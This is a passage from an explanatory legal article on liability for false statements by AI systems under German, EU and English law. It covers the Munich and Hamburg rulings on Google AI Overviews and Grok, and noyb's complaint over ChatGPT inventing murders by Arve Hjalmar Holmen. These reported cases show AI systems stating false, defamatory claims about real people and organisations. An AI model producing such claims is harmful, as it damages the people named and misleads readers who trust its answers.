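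An appeals court may take years to reach that question. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a federal appeals panel in San Francisco dismissed Meta's immediate appeals after a lower court partly refused it Section 230 protection. In the western states that court covers, a company that loses on Section 230 early will therefore usually have to continue the case before it can appeal, which is expensive for both sides. Many cases end before an appeal. Starbuck, for example, later dropped his case against Meta, Claims Journal reports.

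## Liability in Germany, the European Union and Britain

In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held that the AI Overviews above Google's search results are Google's own statements, and it ordered the company to stop repeating false accusations against two publishing companies. American courts have not decided whose statement an AI-written answer is.

### The Munich ruling against Google

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the case began on 20 January 2026 with a search for the name of the publishers' online shop plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, a second overview also mentioned unexpected bills after telephone calls. The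 judgment does not name the model that wrote the overviews.

Google's software had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied the same day, but only to say that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and to point to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The accusations later disappeared from the overviews, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the shop with the other firm. But the court found that Google had not compared the disputed text with its sources, even after the complaints.

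Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, generally requires a search engine to act only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, and PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the Munich judges' three reasons for refusing. The overviews used their own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Finally, the publishers would have had nobody else to sue, because the linked sites had never made those claims.

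The judges also noted that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and that people can use the internet without AI summaries.

If Nora Tellwright lived in Germany and sued over Grok's reply, only part of this reasoning would help her, because the accusation did appear in the posts that Grok retrieved and she could in principle sue the people who wrote them. But Grok also answered in its own words. In the Munich case, Google argued that some of the complaints about the publishers came from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted those complaints by composing its own statements from them, and that reviews by unknown users did not show that the complaints were true. By the same reasoning, forty posts by strangers would not show that the accusation against Tellwright was true.

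Google had the burden of proof because the accusations were damaging. The claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers lost on that point because they hadn't disproved it. An accusation of a hit-and-run would clearly be damaging enough.

Google could not use the hosting exemption in the European Union's Digital Services Act because the overviews were its own content. That exemption covers what users post, and it is narrower than Section 230 because a platform loses it if it doesn't act quickly once it knows a post is illegal. X could therefore become liable for the forty posts themselves if it ignored a well-founded notice from Tellwright.

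### Disclaimers and free speech

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the AI overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made a complete statement, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for them.

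This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in *Walters*, but the facts also differed. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document, whereas the publishers' accusers saw no such warning in the overview. A clear caveat inside the answer might still help a company's case in Germany.

The judges accepted that Google can rely on the constitutional protection of free speech. They classed the statement that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But they gave little weight to Google's interest in this opinion, because it came from an algorithm and so expressed nobody's conviction, and because offering AI search is mainly a business activity. The opinion also rested on the false claim that the shop was connected with the other companies. A newspaper that based the same opinion on that claim might well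 have lost too, so the outcome probably didn't depend on giving software less freedom of speech than people.

### How settled the German position is

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual. The theory may not last, because the ruling is only an interim injunction, which protects the claimant without a full trial, and Google planned to challenge it, as Tech Times reported on 12 June (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

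Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in LG Berlin II (2026), a case about AI summaries of perfume imitations. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges saw the summaries as information from other websites, for which the search engine supplied only the technical framework. Grünecker finds this view more realistic and warns that the Munich approach could push companies to suppress too much.

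That warning deserves some weight, since an overview that reports a genuine scam protects its readers. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and whether a summary counts as Google's own advertising is a separate question from whether Google is liable for a false accusation in it. In an earlier case, which PPC Land also describes, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but it ruled against the surgeon who had sued because the overview was not false.

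### Grok's post about Campact

A German court has also ruled on one of Grok's public replies. On 6 August 2025, when Grok 4 was xAI's current model, Grok answered a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. Grok included Campact, a campaign group, and said the federal government provided a large share of its funding. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes the claim as untrue. Grok identified its sources only as a television news programme and "Bundestag reports", much as its answer about Christi Hill cited "public reports".

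On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited a statement that Campact received state money (LG Hamburg, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies xAI as the defendant. Campact denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation in context, xAI had to show that it was true, but it offered no evidence.

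The court attributed the post to xAI because xAI operated the account and was responsible for what appeared there. By presenting the statements on the account, xAI had at least adopted them as its own, even though software had written them. The judges thought users would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

This reasoning would suit Tellwright better than the Munich judgment does. It depends on whose account published the reply, so the court did not have to consider whether the accusation had first appeared in other people's posts. But the order is only three pages long, the court held no hearing, and xAI offered no defence on the facts. The published copy lists as unknown whether the order is final. If xAI argued that Grok had merely summarised its users' posts, a court might need to give more than the two sentences of reasoning in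 this order.

The judges accepted jurisdiction because Grok had written in German, under a German post, about a German association. An English reply about Tellwright might give a German court less reason to hear the case, even if people in Germany could read it.

### The right to accurate personal data

Data protection law protects only individuals, so the publishers in Munich could not use it, but it offers someone like Tellwright a separate route. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that uses personal data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can ask the company to correct their data and, in certain circumstances, to erase it. If it refuses, they can complain to a regulator or go to court, where they can also claim compensation. Britain kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU.

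xAI might argue that it accurately records what its users post. That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about a quoted post, but a poor one to a complaint about "The driver was Nora Tellwright", which is a statement about her.

The best-known complaint about a chatbot's false accusation concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. All of this was false, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. Those details would let a neighbour recognise him easily and make the rest harder to dismiss. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The complaint does not name the model version.

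noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. It argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation. Ireland's regulator has nevertheless taken the lead, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing it. An earlier complaint about inaccurate ChatGPT data was also pending after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

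### Deleting an answer, changing a model and removing its sources

Holmen asked for the answer to be deleted and the model to be changed. Deleting the answer doesn't stop the system from writing the same thing for the next person who asks. Changing the model means fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. This is harder than correcting a database because the model has no entry on Holmen that an engineer could edit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said in noyb's earlier case, about a date of birth, that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts.

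ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. Search helped him because the model had generated a false account of murders and nothing on the web supported it. In Tellwright's case, search caused the error. The model had no information about her before that evening, so fine-tuning it would do little to help, and deleting Grok's reply would leave the forty posts in place.

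To stop the accusation from coming back, she would have to get X to take the posts down or get xAI to stop retrieving them in answers about her. She could ask X to erase them, although the right to erasure has an exception for free expression. For the request to xAI, the EU's Court of Justice created a similar right against search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). It can require Google to drop a page from the results for a person's name while the page itself stays online. In a 2022 case, the court held that people using this right must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but don't need to win a lawsuit against the website first. Tellwright's work record would be good evidence. Whether the same right covers a chatbot's live search seems to be untested.

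British courts may soon say more about Grok and data protection. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images that users made with Grok, which is a different kind of claim. She is seeking compensation and lasting technical measures, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI denies liability, arguing partly that it did not determine what users typed. That argument would be weaker against Tellwright, since the stranger only asked who the driver was and Grok supplied the name.

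### A person in Christi Hill's position

English defamation law favours claimants more than American law does. A claimant suing the main publisher of a statement does not have to prove fault, and a defendant who says the statement is true has to prove it. The Defamation Act 2013, most of which applies only in England and Wales, made claims harder to win by requiring claimants to show that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual or likely effect, not just on how bad the words sound.

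Grok had falsely named Hill as one of the officers who arrested a dying student. Naming her that week was probably defamatory. xAI could argue that it did not accuse her of wrongdoing, because the police watchdog was treating the officers as witnesses. But a court would ask what ordinary readers understood at the time, and many of them had just watched officers handcuff a man who kept saying he had been stabbed.

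The death threats show that many people believed the accusation, but Hill, like Tellwright in an American court, would have to separate the harm Grok did from the harm other people's posts did. *Lachaux* would help her, because the Supreme Court upheld an older rule that a defendant generally can't use other people's publication of the same accusation to show that the claimant's reputation was already damaged. Hill would still need evidence of the effect of Grok's own post.

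The Act also gives website operators a defence for statements they did not post. The claimant can defeat it by showing that she could not identify the author, that she sent the operator a proper notice, and that the operator failed to follow a set procedure. The operator generally has 48 hours to pass the complaint to the author, and it must remove the post if the author doesn't reply within about five days. The defence could protect X against a claim over the anonymous posts about Hill, provided it dealt with her notices in time.

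It fits Grok's reply badly, because the reply came from xAI's own account. If a separate company ran the website, that company could say that xAI had posted the statement, but Hill would then know whom to sue. xAI would have a better argument in a 2009 High Court decision, *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*, which held that Google was not the publisher of search excerpts that its software produced without human input. Those excerpts copied text from other websites, though, while Grok wrote a new sentence and published it under its own name.

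Hill would also have to persuade the court that England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue an American company. That should not be difficult, because Hill is a former Hampshire officer and the accusation concerns an arrest in Southampton.

There is no public sign that she has brought a claim, and no English court appears to have ruled on a defamation claim over a chatbot's answer. The usual time limit for suing is one year from publication, so she has until early June 2027.

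### Comparing the routes

The table includes the American route for comparison. The times come from single cases, except the English one, which is a rough general figure.

| Route | Speed | Cost to the claimant | Burden of proof | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German injunction | 48 days after Grok's post in Hamburg; 115 days after the warning letter in Munich | Fairly low; the loser pays fees on a statutory scale | The company must show that a damaging statement is true | A ban backed by fines of up to €250,000 per breach |
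| Complaint to a data protection regulator | No decision for Holmen after 20 months | Normally free | The regulator investigates, but the complainant should show that the data are wrong | Correction, erasure or a fine, but no compensation |
| English defamation claim | Often more than a year to reach trial | High; the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs | The claimant shows serious harm; the defendant proves truth | Damages, an injunction and a published summary of the judgment |
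| American defamation claim | Nine months for Starbuck to learn that his case against Google could proceed | High; each side usually pays its own lawyers | The claimant proves fault and usually falsity | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |

A German injunction looks like the best first step for anyone who can seek one. The Hamburg court valued Campact's case at €10,000. Statutory fees for a dispute of that size come to a few thousand euros at most, although specialist lawyers may charge more. An injunction, unlike damages, doesn't require the claimant to prove that the company was at fault.

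An injunction also covers future answers. The Munich court banned the accusations even though they had already disappeared, because Google had not signed a binding undertaking and its software might produce them again. Such an injunction would help Tellwright, but she would still need to take separate action against the people who posted the accusation.

The fastest of these rulings took almost seven weeks, so none of these routes is fast enough for the first night. A direct complaint to the company could work sooner, and it helps with a later case because the company can no longer claim that nobody had told it. That mattered in Munich and would matter for actual malice in the United States. A useful complaint would include a saved copy of the answer, the time it appeared and evidence that it is false.

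Collecting damages from an American company can also be difficult. The SPEECH Act, a federal law of 2010, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets American standards of free speech, and also preserves Section 230 protection. If Hill won damages in London and xAI refused to pay, she might have to collect from whatever assets the company has outside the United States.
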